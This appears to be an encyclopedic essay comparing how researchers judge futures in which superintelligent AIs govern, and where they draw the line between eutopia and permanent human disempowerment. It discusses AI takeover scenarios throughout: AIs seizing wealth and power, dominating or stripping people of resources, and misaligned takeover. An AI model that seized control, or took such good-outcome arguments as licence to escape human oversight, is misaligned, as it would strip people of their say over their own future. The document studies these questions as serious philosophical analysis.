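# Good futures without human control and human disempowerment: where researchers draw the line for AI futures

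## Living well and being in charge are two different questions

In discussions of artificial intelligence, human disempowerment means that humanity loses the ability to decide which way civilisation goes. Writers usually treat it as one of the bad outcomes, short of extinction, that could follow from building machines far more capable than people. But losing that ability does not have to make anyone's daily life worse. Some researchers expect a long-run future in which artificial minds run the world and people live well, perhaps better than anyone lives now. Writers call some of these futures eutopia and others permanent disempowerment, and they disagree about what separates the two.

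Two imaginary futures are both set a hundred years after machines took over. In both, superintelligences (artificial minds far more capable than any human or human institution at nearly everything) run the economy, the courts and the defence of the planet. People are healthy and rich, live where they like, and mostly do what they want. In the *open future*, anyone who wishes can add memory, think faster, live for thousands of years, and eventually match the minds that run things. In the *capped future*, people can also enhance themselves, but there is a permanent limit on how capable and influential beings who began as humans may become.

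Two futures could give people the same lives at year 100 even if only one has a hard ceiling on how much people can matter in the long run, because no one has come near that ceiling yet. Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Levels of Doom*, would still call only the capped future disempowerment, because for him a good future has no such ceiling.

The justification for that has to lie in what people could come to do in later years, since daily life is the same in both futures and machines run the courts in year 100 in both. A twelve-year-old whose parents decide nearly everything and an adult whom a court has placed under guardianship for life may have weeks that look much alike, but only the adult has lost something for good. But many people in the open future may never want to become anything grander than they are, and it's fair to ask what they gain from an option they never use.

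### The vocabulary

The *cosmic endowment* is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could eventually reach and use. Nesov, in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, puts it at about 4 billion galaxies. With that much available, people could live splendidly even if machines kept practically all of it and left them a tiny fraction. Nesov thinks some such arrangement is a likely result of the present course of AI development, provided the AIs care about humanity at least slightly. Having so small a share could also put a ceiling on people's growth, even if nobody forbade them to grow further. A given amount of matter supports only so much computation, so a mind with a small share can't grow to the size of the minds that hold the rest.

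In arguments over whether AI will kill everyone, *extinction* means that no humans are left. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) finds this definition unsuitable for judging how bad an event is, for two reasons. First, humanity will die out some day whatever anyone does, so the concern should be dying out early. Second, the definition is too closely tied to one species. It would be no disaster in itself if our descendants evolved into something else, and Greaves extends this to other successors, including artificial ones, as long as they have the intelligence and capacity for feeling that made humans special. She settles instead on the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that began on Earth. By that standard, intelligent, sentient machines could replace every human without an extinction taking place.

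The most cited definition of *existential risk*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, has a similarly broad subject. In Greaves's light rewording of his 2013 text, an existential catastrophe either brings Earth-originating intelligent life to a premature end or permanently and drastically destroys its potential for desirable future development. The definition doesn't mention humans or who is in charge. So whether the capped future is an existential catastrophe depends on what one thinks the machines will do with the galaxies, and on whether their achievements can make up for what people will never get to do.

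It also depends on what "potential" means. Greaves takes it to mean expected value, the average of how good the future might turn out to be, with each possibility weighted by its probability. She rejects defining it as the value of the best future still possible. If a totalitarian regime took over the world and had about a 1% chance of ever falling, the best future would still be possible, so potential in this sense would not have dropped, yet the takeover would plainly be a catastrophe. She also rejects defining it as how well things would go if humanity followed the best possible policy from here on, since many of the disasters people fear are disasters precisely because nobody expects humanity to follow such a policy. The choice of definition matters for the capped future. If there were a 1% chance that the machines would one day lift the ceiling, the ceiling would not reduce potential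 at all on the best-case definition, but on Greaves's definition it would do nearly as much damage as a ceiling that was certain to stay.

*P(doom)* is a person's stated probability that AI leads to a terrible outcome, often given without saying which outcomes count. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who formerly led a team at the AI company Anthropic, gave 70–80% by 2100 in a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, where "doom" meant the destruction of much of what humanity values. Someone who shared all of Duvenaud's expectations but used "doom" only for human extinction could give a much lower figure. Nesov notes that people also rarely specify the date at which to judge whether doom has happened.

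The word *eutopia* comes from the Greek for "good place". Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, contrasted it with "utopia" in *Eutopia is Scary* (2009). He complained that utopias are reassuring and dull. He thought a future that was really better than the present would unsettle us because of the improvements themselves, not because of some hidden flaw. Benjamin Franklin, similarly, might admit that life had improved since the eighteenth century and still find ours disgusting and frightening. But Yudkowsky added that very few of the changes that would disturb us are improvements. Our discomfort at the idea of machines running the world is therefore poor evidence of whether that world would be good or bad.

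Sixteen years later, *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) defined a eutopia as a future with at least 90% of the value of the best one humanity could feasibly reach. This is a far more demanding standard than a pleasant world, and it differs from Yudkowsky's definition. Neither definition includes human control.

### Power to and power over

"In charge" is also vague. In *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) analyzes it using an older distinction from the theory of power, between *power to*, the capacity to do a broad range of things, and *power over*, the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not.

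A group can gain power to do things while losing power over other people. For example, suppose the council of a fishing village of 300 people runs the ferry, the school and a clinic with one nurse. It can tell the crew when to sail and the nurse when to open. Then the province takes over all three services, buys faster boats and puts a surgeon within half an hour of every house. The villagers can now have an operation and be home the next day, or study engineering without moving away, but their council can no longer give anyone orders. If villagers may stand for the provincial assembly, their position is something like that of people in the open future, but if no one from the village may ever hold a provincial post, it is more like the capped one.

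Bales builds three kinds of disempowerment from these two notions. *Domination* is one party's illegitimate power over another. He thinks the definition must include legitimacy because a decent basketball coach has a great deal of power over the players but doesn't disempower them, because they agreed to it and the coach uses it for their good. The standing ability to give orders is enough for domination, even if no orders are given. AIs that had seized wealth and political power and could ignore human interests would plausibly dominate people even if they never used that power.

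*Incapacitation* happens when AIs undermine people's ability to get food and shelter, form friendships and build a life that is meaningful to them. *Disenfranchisement* is the loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Bales treats it as a matter of degree and defines it for the species as a whole, so humanity is not disenfranchised if a single human dictator steers the world, however little say everyone else has.

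Bales argues that AIs could gain power without humans losing it, and that the argument to the contrary switches between two meanings of "power". One is domination, which one side gains at the other's expense, because whoever dominates must have someone to dominate. The other is "power to", the ability to do things, which many people can gain at once. A researcher who cures cancer becomes rich and can do more, and so can the patients. People who predict that AIs will seek power have this second meaning in mind, since money, energy and computers are useful for almost any goal. For the AIs' gains to disempower humans, something else would have to happen too. For instance, the AIs might take resources that people depend on, or use their new means to control people.

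How likely that step is depends partly on what the machines want. A system whose whole aim is to advise on one stock trade within the next minute has no use for civilisation. A system that wants as much money as possible, with no limit of time or method, might strip people of whatever they need to live. The strength of the machines matters too, and in an odd way. AIs would want power over people either for their labour or to stop them from interfering, and both motives fade once human work is worthless to the machines and human resistance harmless. Bales calls the band in between, where AIs can overpower people and still have a reason to, a Goldilocks zone. He allows that disempowerment of this sort could be temporary, ending when the machines have outgrown any interest in us. (Machines with unlimited appetites could still ruin people by taking their resources. That requires no power over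 anyone.)

Bales regards the existing case for the most radical forms of disempowerment as speculative, and he mostly declines to say how bad each form would be. But his terms help distinguish living well from being in charge. In both the open future and the capped one, nobody has been incapacitated, and people can build the lives they want. Yet in year 100 both populations are disenfranchised, or very nearly so. Whether they are also dominated is harder to judge, because it depends on what would make the machines' power legitimate. The answer seems to be the same for both populations in year 100, unless a promise that people may one day share that power helps to make it legitimate now.

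### Four kinds of future

Crossing the two questions gives a grid with one future in each cell.

| | Humans steer civilisation | Humans do not steer civilisation |
|---|---|---|
| **Good lives** | Elected governments keep the last word and use superintelligences as engineers and advisers | Superintelligences make every large decision and look after people well |
| **Bad lives** | A dictator uses advanced AI to hold the whole world for good, and most people live miserably | AIs take nearly all resources, and the surviving humans struggle to feed and shelter themselves |

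The dictatorship belongs on the left because, as Bales counts, humans are still in control there, if only in a minimal sense. Greaves describes a version in which only the regime's inner circle knows that its AI has made the takeover permanent, while everyone else keeps hoping for a revolt that cannot succeed. She gives this as an example of an existential catastrophe. So moving from left to right is not always a loss. Bales remarks that a cruel dictator losing control of society differs from people losing democratic control of it.

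Good lives under human control may not be a stable option. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, describes two ways things might go after people have learned to make AI do as they intend. One is an equilibrium in which AIs outclass humans by a widening margin and humans somehow keep effective control. The other is to accept that humans will not control the future and try to make it good anyway, which he thinks is extremely hard but possible. Nesov goes further and assumes that if humanity has a future at all, it will live under superintelligent governance, whether the AIs seized power or humans fully succeeded in building machines that share their interests. If he is right, nearly all good long-run futures fall in the top right cell, and anyone who uses a word that condemns the whole cell also condemns those futures.

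Authors disagree on whether that cell holds one kind of future or two. Mowshowitz uses "disempowerment" for any future that humans do not control, and asks separately whether that future is good. Nesov splits the cell at the hard ceiling. One reason others see no split, he reports, is that many people already feel they have no influence on the world and are doing fine, so a comfortable future without influence looks to them like more of the same. Moorhouse and MacAskill would also split the cell, but by how much of the achievable value a future contains. They think control matters because of its effects. They mention that digital beings with full voting rights could soon outvote humans, which would be a disaster if something about human values is distinctively important, but might not be otherwise.

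Part of this disagreement is about timing. The grid shows who is steering at one moment, and in year 100 the open and capped futures sit in the same cell. A million years later, some people in the open future may have grown enough to steer. That future would then move to the left side of the grid, at least for anyone who counts such vast and altered beings as human, while the capped future stays on the right forever.

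The remaining questions are harder to settle by being more precise. Bales considers a humanity that flourishes in its own corner with no say over the wider civilisation, and he can't fully separate whether to call this disempowerment from whether it is bad. He suggests that the more undesirable the loss of influence is, the more reasonable it is to call it disempowerment. Anyone who agrees with him needs a reason for thinking such a future bad that doesn't depend on calling it disempowerment.

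## A test based on whether people can keep growing

Nesov thinks such a future is bad because the people in it could never grow past a certain point. In *Levels of Doom*, he sorts the long-run results of AI into three levels: extinction, disempowerment and eutopia.

Telling disempowerment from extinction mostly requires specifying a date. A reader of the essay remembered a poll about a future in which everyone now alive has a happy life and dies of old age, but no more babies are born. After fifty years that future is at best disempowerment, and after a hundred and fifty it is extinction. Nesov says the boundary between disempowerment and eutopia is murkier, and he draws it by asking whether people can keep growing.

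### What people must be able to become

In a eutopia, biological humans have the resources and the freedom to become transhuman, meaning far more capable than any person today, with "no hard ceiling on relevance in the long run". To think a thousand times faster, for example, a person would need both enough computers and the AIs' permission to use them that way.

People could be free to grow more capable without limit and still have no say in what happens. Nesov rules out futures in which AIs let only some people grow, and only into powerful but "purely ornamental roles". For example, a woman might spend two thousand years becoming as clever as the AIs that run the courts. They then give her a seat on the highest court, with robes and a staff, but decide every case without her.

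To count as permanent disempowerment, the ceiling must also be lower for people than for AIs, because every mind has limits. Nesov thinks even superintelligences are limited by the matter they can reach, the speed of light and the accelerating expansion of the universe. He later described permanent disempowerment as denying originally-human minds (minds that began as humans, whatever they have since become) the potential to eventually match the superintelligences that began as AIs.

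A ban on all growth fails the test. Nesov also rules out some narrower bans, on thinking faster, on saving a copy of one's mind to go back to, and on running several copies at once on non-biological hardware. A government of machines could impose only these bans and still look generous by offering everyone perfect health and a thousand years of schooling. But Nesov's *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* lists speed, easy copying and the ability to merge what many copies have learned as advantages that AIs have over people even at equal intelligence. Someone confined to one biological brain would never catch up, however long the schooling lasted.

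He also excludes worlds where AIs let people die unwillingly of old age or disease. This condition is partly about how good people's lives are, but it also concerns growth, because people who die can't keep growing. The word "unwillingly" makes an exception for people who want a life of the traditional length.

The test doesn't require anyone to grow, but people who choose to must be able to direct their own growth. Suppose the machines offered a standard treatment that turned anybody into a superintelligence within a year. People who took it would face no limit on their growth, but the machines would have decided what each of them became. If the treatment were the only way to grow, the future would fail the test. Nesov accepts that people may find it hard to direct their own growth, and writes that it may be no more straightforward than achieving some kind of world-class success is today.

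"No hard ceiling" is a claim about what is possible, so Greaves's objection to measuring potential by the best future still possible applies to it. If the law let everyone grow but only one person in a trillion ever managed it, there would be no hard ceiling, but in practice that future would hardly differ from one with a ceiling. The comparison with world-class success would exclude that future if it were read as a rough upper limit on how hard growth may be. Nesov doesn't say whether he means it that way.

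The last condition protects people who remain ordinary biological humans, become biological humans again, or take their time growing up, and requires that they have reasonable resources. Nesov expects some of this protection to come from beings who were originally human, have grown powerful, and happen to think it worth ensuring.

### Why machines may be in charge

None of these conditions requires people to be in charge in year 100. Nesov expects superintelligent governance in any future that humanity has, so if he added that requirement, no future would qualify for his top level.

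He also denies that living in such a world takes people's decisions away from them. In *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* (2025) he compares superintelligence with the laws of physics. Physics already carries out everything a person does, and the person still decides what to do. So a machine that foresees someone's choice, or carries it out on their behalf, has not by that alone made the choice for them. It would do so if it rewrote their brain. Nesov had drawn the same comparison a year earlier, in *Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do*, where he added that the potential for manipulation or physical destruction doesn't set a superintelligence apart from the physical world. (Telling a person's own decisions from ones a machine has induced takes more work, and he attempts it by way of hypothetical histories of the person's life.)

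The growth test depends on something like this argument, because if every decision in a superintelligent world really belonged to the machines, nobody could grow "under their own direction" there. But the argument covers only what people decide about their own lives and minds. A woman who decides to learn Portuguese, or to double her memory, hasn't decided anything about where civilisation is heading. In Nesov's eutopia, people may have no control over the course of events for a very long time, though they keep the chance to gain it.

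He allows such a long delay because engineers, human or artificial, may find ways to build new superintelligences from scratch, while a person who wants to become one and still be the same person may have to go slowly. People would then start out behind and stay behind for a very long time, even if everything went well. In the long run, he expects minds that began as humans to have the same potential as minds that began as AIs.

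Nesov applies the same standard to AIs. Superintelligences built from scratch could overtake the first AIs of roughly human ability. In his view, those early AIs would escape permanent disempowerment if they could still grow up at their own pace, even if the superintelligences already managed the infrastructure. He holds that any weaker party, human or AI, can accept stronger neighbours and even stronger governors as long as it can keep growing.

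### Slight, moderate and strong

In later comments, Nesov graded permanent disempowerment as slight, moderate or strong, according to how much of the cosmic endowment the future of humanity gets. It is slight if some nontrivial part goes to AIs that are not a good part of humanity's future, and strong if humanity gets only a trivial part, such as the Solar System. Moderate cases lie between these, and he counts them as existential catastrophes under Bostrom's definition, but he gives no figures for where they begin or end.

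Nesov uses *the future of humanity* to mean all the minds and developments that originate in present human civilisation. In the far future, it may contain no biological humans, and many of its members may never have been human. AIs that are alien enough fall outside it, unless humanity's future would on reflection endorse them as a good part of itself. Galaxies run by artificial minds therefore count as humanity's own if people are glad to have those minds as heirs. Two people could agree on who controls every galaxy and still disagree about how disempowered humanity is, because one regards the AIs in charge as heirs and the other regards them as strangers.

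Nesov measures disempowerment by resources because minds run on matter. If a mind were spread over several stars, signals between its parts would take years, so he expects the largest tightly connected minds to gather their matter around one star. A living person could in principle grow to that size but would need a star to do it, and Nesov says people may get a metaphorical server rack instead.

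However, humanity's share can be tiny even when each person's ceiling is high. Suppose AIs left humanity the Milky Way and took the other four billion or so galaxies. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, more than ten for every person now alive. Humanity's share would be trivial, and its disempowerment would presumably be strong on the later scale, but everyone alive today could still grow as large as the largest minds anywhere.

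*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* gives part of an answer, which is that usable resources will run low everywhere in the very distant future, and a small share limits how long individuals and civilisations of a given size can last. One could add that eight billion star-sized minds won't matter much beside the inhabitants of four billion galaxies. Both points seem right, but the second is about how much humanity matters collectively, and the original test was mainly about what AIs allow a person to become. Someone who cares only about how far each person can grow could be content with one galaxy.

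### Four people

Suppose Marta doubles her memory at sixty, runs three copies of herself to learn three trades, and then merges them. After a thousand years of growth, the machines are still far ahead of her. She may never catch up, just as a gifted runner may never reach the Olympics. Under Nesov's test, she is still not disempowered, because she has the matter and tools to continue and nobody has fixed a point where she must stop. Her slow progress is not evidence of such a limit.

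Idris keeps bees and wants to go on doing so. He has no more say over civilisation than he would in the capped future, and he doesn't want any. His life passes the test if he has enough to live on, doctors keep him from dying against his will, and he can still change his mind at nine hundred. Nesov suggests part of what people like Idris gain from an option they never use: if Marta and others like her become powerful, some of them may look after the people who stayed behind. In a capped future, no one who began as a human could become strong enough to do that. The benefit is modest, because Nesov says only that some of the grown-up beings may "happen to" care, and machines with a little kindness could give Idris the same life.

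Wen wants what Marta has, and the machines refuse. Whether this makes her disempowered depends on why they refuse. Nesov thinks that any change to a mind risks producing someone the original person would not endorse, and that becoming a superintelligence without a well-developed method would be about as bad an idea as building one in 2029. If the machines are asking Wen to wait two hundred years for a safe method, she has probably lost nothing that matters under his test, but if they will never allow it, she is disempowered.

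Nesov's later scheme gives her case a different label. He ranks some outcomes below permanent disempowerment: those in which AIs constrain or change originally-humans in cruel and unusual ways, or leave them too little autonomy over their own development. Withholding the tools for growth is one of his examples. Under this scheme, the capped future is permanent disempowerment if people are allowed to grow but have too little matter to do it with, and falls into the worse, cruel category if the AIs forbid growth.

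Tomas is limited by the shortage of matter. He has the same tools as Marta and no law restricts him, but humanity's whole share of matter is tiny, and his part of it would only fill the server rack. He grows as fast as she does for a while, then stops permanently at a level the machines would consider small. Nesov counts him as permanently disempowered and thinks his situation is much more likely than Wen's, because machines would save nothing by refusing Wen but would have to give up matter to help Tomas. Although Wen is treated worse, Tomas's limit may last longer for the same reason, since the machines could quickly drop their objection to Wen.

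People with far larger budgets than Tomas's can have the same complaint. *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality* (2026) responds to a scenario in which the distribution of wealth from before advanced AI turns into permanent property rights over galaxies. The essay points out that a thousand galaxies contain about a thousand times the negentropy of one (roughly, the usable order that a mind consumes to think and stay alive). A bigger mansion soon stops making anyone much happier, but extra years of life are not obviously like that. The owner of one galaxy would live an extremely long time, but would have to die about a thousand times sooner than the owner of a thousand. The author would still feel lucky to get this future. Other humans hold most of the galaxies in it, so by Nesov's measure humanity as a whole may have lost nothing, even though a person at the bottom faces a limit as firm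 as Tomas's.

### What "permanent" adds

Marta and Tomas look the same in year 100, just as the open and capped futures do. Tomas may have used only a thousandth of his share by then. An inspector visiting that year would have to ask how much matter each person can ever get to tell them apart.

Checking who owns what at the time of the visit isn't enough either. *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality* discusses handing out space in stages, for instance 10% at once, another 10% after a century and another 10% after a millennium. It favors such plans partly because people can correct mistakes between rounds. Suppose machines made humanity an offer of this kind. In year 50, people would own 10% of the resources, the same share as a population limited to 10% forever, but their share could still grow.

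The first population would be relying on a promise it couldn't enforce. If the machines were likely to break it, the two populations would be in much the same position. Marta's position has the same weakness, since the minds that leave her free to grow in year 100 could change the rules in year 101, long before she could stop them. Calling a future eutopia or permanent disempowerment in Nesov's sense therefore partly means predicting how the powerful will behave for a very long time. Nobody can predict that with much confidence from the present arrangements.

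Some losses become permanent even if nobody decides they should. Nesov estimates that for every few years a civilisation delays setting out, the expansion of the universe puts one more galaxy out of reach, on average. Running minds also uses up resources. If the AIs relented after a trillion years, they could give humanity only what was left.

### Whether growth matters this much

Many people don't want to become star-sized minds and would be uneasy living next to one. Nesov remarked that his account of agency might be "too unapologetically transhumanist for most readers", since it allows for people who exist only inside a superintelligence's imagination. The growth test seems open to the same worry, but it already includes his answer, which is that people grow only if they choose to, and those who don't still get their share.

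This protects Idris, but it doesn't make the test neutral. Suppose five thousand islanders regard enhancement as a kind of death and vote unanimously to ban it on their island forever, binding grandchildren who never voted. Nesov's test seems to require that a grandchild who wants to grow be free to, which means the islanders' idea of a good world may not be possible in Nesov's eutopia. Siding with the grandchild is defensible, and most liberals would probably do it, but it depends on a view about what matters in a life that the islanders don't share.

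A reader of *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* asked why intelligent beings should always want more, when many wisdom traditions praise balance and detachment. Another reader answered that contented minds are unlikely to restrain greedy ones and likely to be outcompeted by them. This risk is a good reason to guarantee Idris his land, but it doesn't give him a reason to want to grow. A commenter on *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality* suggested that staying unenhanced for a million years might be the best choice for some people.

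Even people who hope for radically longer lives disagree about what they would lose in a bad AI future. *Varieties of Doom*, an essay on the different outcomes people fear from AI, lists the loss of a deathless future as one of them. It says the community around LessWrong, the online forum where much of this debate takes place, cares about defeating death and not about superhuman powers. Anyone with those priorities might be satisfied with a future in which nobody died unwillingly but nobody could grow, though Nesov would not be.

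A different complaint is that Nesov counts as a loss something hardly anyone expects to have. The LessWrong commenter greg suggested replacing the word "disempowerment" with "current status quo", which he imagined most people would be quite happy with. He called the gap between that and extinction "essentially infinite". The AI researcher Matthew Barnett replied that he, too, was much less worried about disempowerment than about extinction, but that disempowerment could happen in very bad ways, and he would rather humanity not be like a pet in a zoo.

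Most people today have almost no influence on the world, but that isn't guaranteed to be permanent, since their descendants could have more. Still, greg is surely right about how large the gap between the two futures is for most people alive now. Someone who would die in one and live happily to a great age in the other has little reason to think much about what happens to the Andromeda galaxy.

Other critics told Nesov that people judge the future by comparing it with the present, and that failing to gain resources nobody has yet is disappointing at worst. He answered that humanity is the only known intelligent species in a position to claim those resources, and that having them within reach is the status quo until someone builds a rival. He allowed that if the baseline is instead the present drift towards AI, humanity has mostly lost them already, but he denied that that drift was ever the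 only possible course.

He presents the growth test as his own assessment, introducing it with the words "for me", and *Levels of Doom* grants that not everyone will consider disempowerment undesirable, or think it can be avoided even in a good future. He has also called the wish to escape it a spiritual need that occurs at least occasionally, which is a modest claim about something that separates two of his three levels.

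One critic took the point about resources further, arguing that even without any AI, humanity might decide that other galaxies cost too much to reach and spend its wealth at home. The critic thought it would be strange to call such a flourishing civilisation doomed. Nesov replied that humanity has time, in principle, to deal with such obstacles before it risks building advanced AI. His own test suggests a better reply. People who stay at home by choice can reconsider in a thousand years, but not if machines have already taken the other galaxies. If they wait long enough, though, the expansion of the universe will leave them with as little as the machines would have left them.

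## A test based on how much value is realised

Some researchers rank futures by how much good each one contains. They would call it a disaster if a civilisation freely chose not to expand into space, because the galaxies it left empty would be wasted, whoever was in charge. They still care who is in charge, but mainly because different rulers would use the galaxies differently.

This ranking can disagree with Nesov's growth test in both directions. A future in which humans can never rise above a certain level fails Nesov's test, but it may lose very little value if the minds above them lead magnificent lives. A future in which everyone can grow forever passes the test even if its people waste most of what they have.

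### Seven grades of future

In 2022, Rob Bensinger sorted possible futures into seven grades and asked his colleague Nate Soares how likely each was. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In their definitions, "the reachable universe" means the cosmic endowment minus whatever aliens hold and can defend.

| Grade | Definition | Soares's estimate for humans on their own |
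|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value | 14% |
| Weak Utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious civilisations of merely human minds | 68% |
| Pretty Good | Worse than Weak Utopia, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 | 3% |
| Conscious Meh | Worse than Pretty Good but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience | 7% |
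| Unconscious Meh | The same, with little or no conscious experience | 7% |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty universe | 1% |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physics allows | close to 0 |

The last column covers a world in which humans never build superintelligence or greatly raise their own intelligence, and no aliens overrun them. Soares gave odds of 10 : 50 : 2 : 5 : 5 : 1 for the first six grades, which convert to the percentages above. He called his numbers rough, unstable and off the cuff.

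That world has about as much human control as anyone could ask for, and Soares thinks it would be a huge tragedy. He expects it to be orders of magnitude worse than a future with superintelligence that does what people would ideally want. (He also doubts that human control would last. If humans never built superintelligence, he would put 50% on evolved aliens taking over and 30% on a misaligned AI that aliens had built, leaving 20% for people keeping their part of the universe.)

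A world can be given an 82% chance of being some kind of utopia and still be called a tragedy because Bensinger defined the top grade by a percentage and the next two by examples. If larger minds could do a thousand times more good with the same matter than the best human civilisations could, Weak Utopia would range from just under 95% of the potential value down to 0.1%.

Soares fears AI for a similar reason. By default, he expects a misaligned superintelligence to kill everyone and fill the reachable universe with something like tiny molecular squiggles, which would be Unconscious Meh. He would be glad to see strange new minds among the stars, but he doubts that misaligned AIs would be conscious. He puts 90% probability on fewer than one in a hundred randomly produced superintelligences being conscious. He grants that misaligned AI could do some good in more scenarios if consciousness turned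 out to be very common.

Bensinger also separated the two questions. In his own answers, he took "misaligned AI" to mean an AI that permanently took control of the future and did something other than exactly what people wanted, whether the result was fairly close to that or wildly different. When a reader asked whose idea of value the grades were based on, he told people to use their own. Two people can therefore grade the same future differently even if they agree about everything that happens in it.

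Soares's view of aliens shows how he weighs control against value. He suspects humanity would be better off meeting aliens than being alone, even though humans would then control fewer galaxies. But if humanity's region were three times as large as its neighbours', he thinks humanity probably shouldn't hand over a third of its stars just to be fair, because he expects most of the value in a mixed universe to come from humans and from their dealings with the aliens.

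### What Yudkowsky calls okay

In Yudkowsky's *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, a question on the prediction-market site Manifold, traders bet on why things will go well, assuming they do. He sets a single threshold for an "okay" outcome, which is at least 20% of the value that people could have got from superintelligence if everything had gone right. For him, everything going right means an AI that carries out what humanity would want if it knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. Existing humans must also not die or suffer any other awful fate.

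Yudkowsky's second condition separately protects people who are alive now. Without it, they could all die and the result might hardly change, since eight billion lives are a tiny part of what four billion galaxies could hold. He doesn't require that these people have any power. One of the possible answers is that an AI nobody could align happens to want a universe full of cheerful conscious life and treats existing humans acceptably. At one point, traders gave that answer 3%, meaning they expected about 3 in 100 okay outcomes to come about that way. They gave 1.3% to a balance among many competing AIs in which humanity survives and gets a big share.

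When a reader asked why the line was at 20%, Yudkowsky called it arbitrary and personal. He said that, given how bad things looked, he would take what was on offer if it was above about 20% and keep looking if it was much below that. The figure depends on that bleak outlook, so someone with better prospects could sensibly hold out for more.

### Surviving and flourishing

Many people who expect superintelligence see little need for such a line. Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of very powerful AI, describes a common view in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. On this view, outcomes are effectively all-or-nothing and depend entirely on whether people manage to align AI. If that were right, hardly any futures would fall in the middle, and it wouldn't matter much whether the line was at 20% or 90%.

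In the essay series *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that most of the room for improvement lies in the middle. He calls the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century *Surviving*, and the expected value of the future if we avoid it *Flourishing*. As an illustration, he supposes that we have an 80% chance of surviving and that the future, if we survive, has 10% of the value of the best feasible one. Removing every threat to survival would raise the chance of surviving by 20 percentage points. At 10% of the best feasible value, that adds 2%. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 90% of the best feasible value in 80% of cases, or 72%, which is 36 times as much.

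On the same numbers, raising the value of futures in which we survive from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk of catastrophe. MacAskill says these figures are close to his own views, though he thinks improving those futures is probably harder than preventing catastrophes. He therefore claims only that the two kinds of work are roughly comparable in value.

MacAskill lists permanent disempowerment alongside extinction as a catastrophe humanity must avoid to survive. But according to a footnote in *No Easy Eutopia*, part of the same series, a society run by AIs could reach a near-best future if the AIs converged on the right moral view and acted on it. Humans might never regain power in that future, yet it would count as survival because almost no value would be missing. MacAskill also describes the futures to avoid as extinction and misaligned AI takeover, so he presumably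 means disempowerment by AIs with nearly worthless aims. Nesov's category of permanent disempowerment is wider, and some futures in it could be good by MacAskill's standard.

The 90% bar for eutopia depends on what counts as the best feasible future, which Moorhouse and MacAskill place at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A future that good would take extraordinary luck or skill. They call a future "mostly great" if it reaches half the value of the best feasible future. They define these amounts by gambles, so one future is more than twice as good as another if a coin toss between it and near-term extinction would be better than a guarantee of the other.

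Moorhouse and MacAskill test their standard on an imagined future they call *common-sense utopia*. In it, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. They have replaced war with bargaining and restored the Earth to a natural paradise, and few animals or digital minds suffer. Moorhouse and MacAskill think even this future could miss out on most of the value that was possible.

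Common-sense utopia may be too small. If value grows with the number of flourishing lives, a galaxy full of them could be worth billions of times more than a future confined to the Solar System. On this view, common-sense utopia would rank only as a Conscious Meh on Bensinger's scale, because a Pretty Good future must be at least as good as a reachable universe full of fairly happy people.

People could also be wrong about what makes a life go well. They might fill the galaxies with permanently blissful machines, which would be a huge waste if friendship, knowledge and achievement matter in themselves. Building rich, effortful lives would be just as wasteful if only pleasure matters. People could divide up space badly too. If whoever arrives first may keep what they find, a few greedy people could end up with nearly everything. Equal shares would give many galaxies to people who squander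 them.

### Why one flaw can cost so much

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest thinking of a future's value as the product of many factors. A future could then score well on average and still lose most of its value because it scores badly on one factor.

Suppose a future's value is the product of its scores, from 0 to 100%, on four factors: how many beings exist, how society treats digital minds, whether it understands wellbeing, and how it shares out space. A future that scores 80% on all four is worth about 41% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), so it isn't even mostly great. A future that scores 100% on three factors and 10% on the fourth has nearly the same average score but is worth only 10%. To be worth 90% with four equal scores, a future has to score above 97% on each.

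If the scores were independent and equally likely to fall anywhere in the range, their average would be above 50% half the time, but their product would be above 50% only about one time in 180. This model is unrealistic, since a society that is wise about one thing is probably wiser about others. But it shows why someone who multiplies the scores expects great futures to be rare even when most things go fairly well.

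Multiplying makes sense when a flaw affects everything else. If people are wrong about what makes a life good, settling twice as many galaxies only doubles the number of lives with that defect. Multiplying makes less sense for flaws that stay in one place. If the inhabitants of one galaxy in ten mistreat digital minds, the other nine galaxies are unaffected, and about a tenth of the value is lost. So the argument is strongest when a civilisation makes one choice for everywhere, and weaker when groups with different values divide the galaxies by agreement.

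### How much loss is drastic?

Bostrom counts a permanent loss of potential as an existential catastrophe only if it is "drastic", and people have very different amounts in mind. One commenter puts the threshold above a 99.999% loss. Even with a threshold of exactly 99.999%, humanity could lose all but 40,000 of four billion equally valuable galaxies without exceeding it. Yudkowsky is far stricter and considers an outcome not okay if more than 80% of the potential value is lost.

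Researchers also differ on what the loss is a percentage of. Yudkowsky, like Moorhouse and MacAskill, compares a future with roughly the best one available. On Greaves's expected-value account, the loss is measured against how good the future could be expected to be before the event.

With MacAskill's illustrative numbers, that expectation is 8% of the best feasible value (an 80% chance of a future worth 10%). Suppose some event then permanently fixes the future's value at 8%. This future would lack 92% of the best feasible value, but it would match the expectation, so the event would not be a catastrophe on Greaves's definition of potential. If the event fixed the value at 4%, it would halve our potential, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that loss is drastic.

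One consequence is that the less value we expect from the future without a takeover, the less a takeover can lose us. If we were already heading for a future worth 1% of the best, a takeover that guaranteed us 1% would leave our potential unchanged. That's a sensible way to judge the takeover, because it didn't make anything worse. But it's a poor way to judge whether the future is good. To know whether humanity ends up in a eutopia, we need to compare that future with the best one.

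### Eight hundred galaxies

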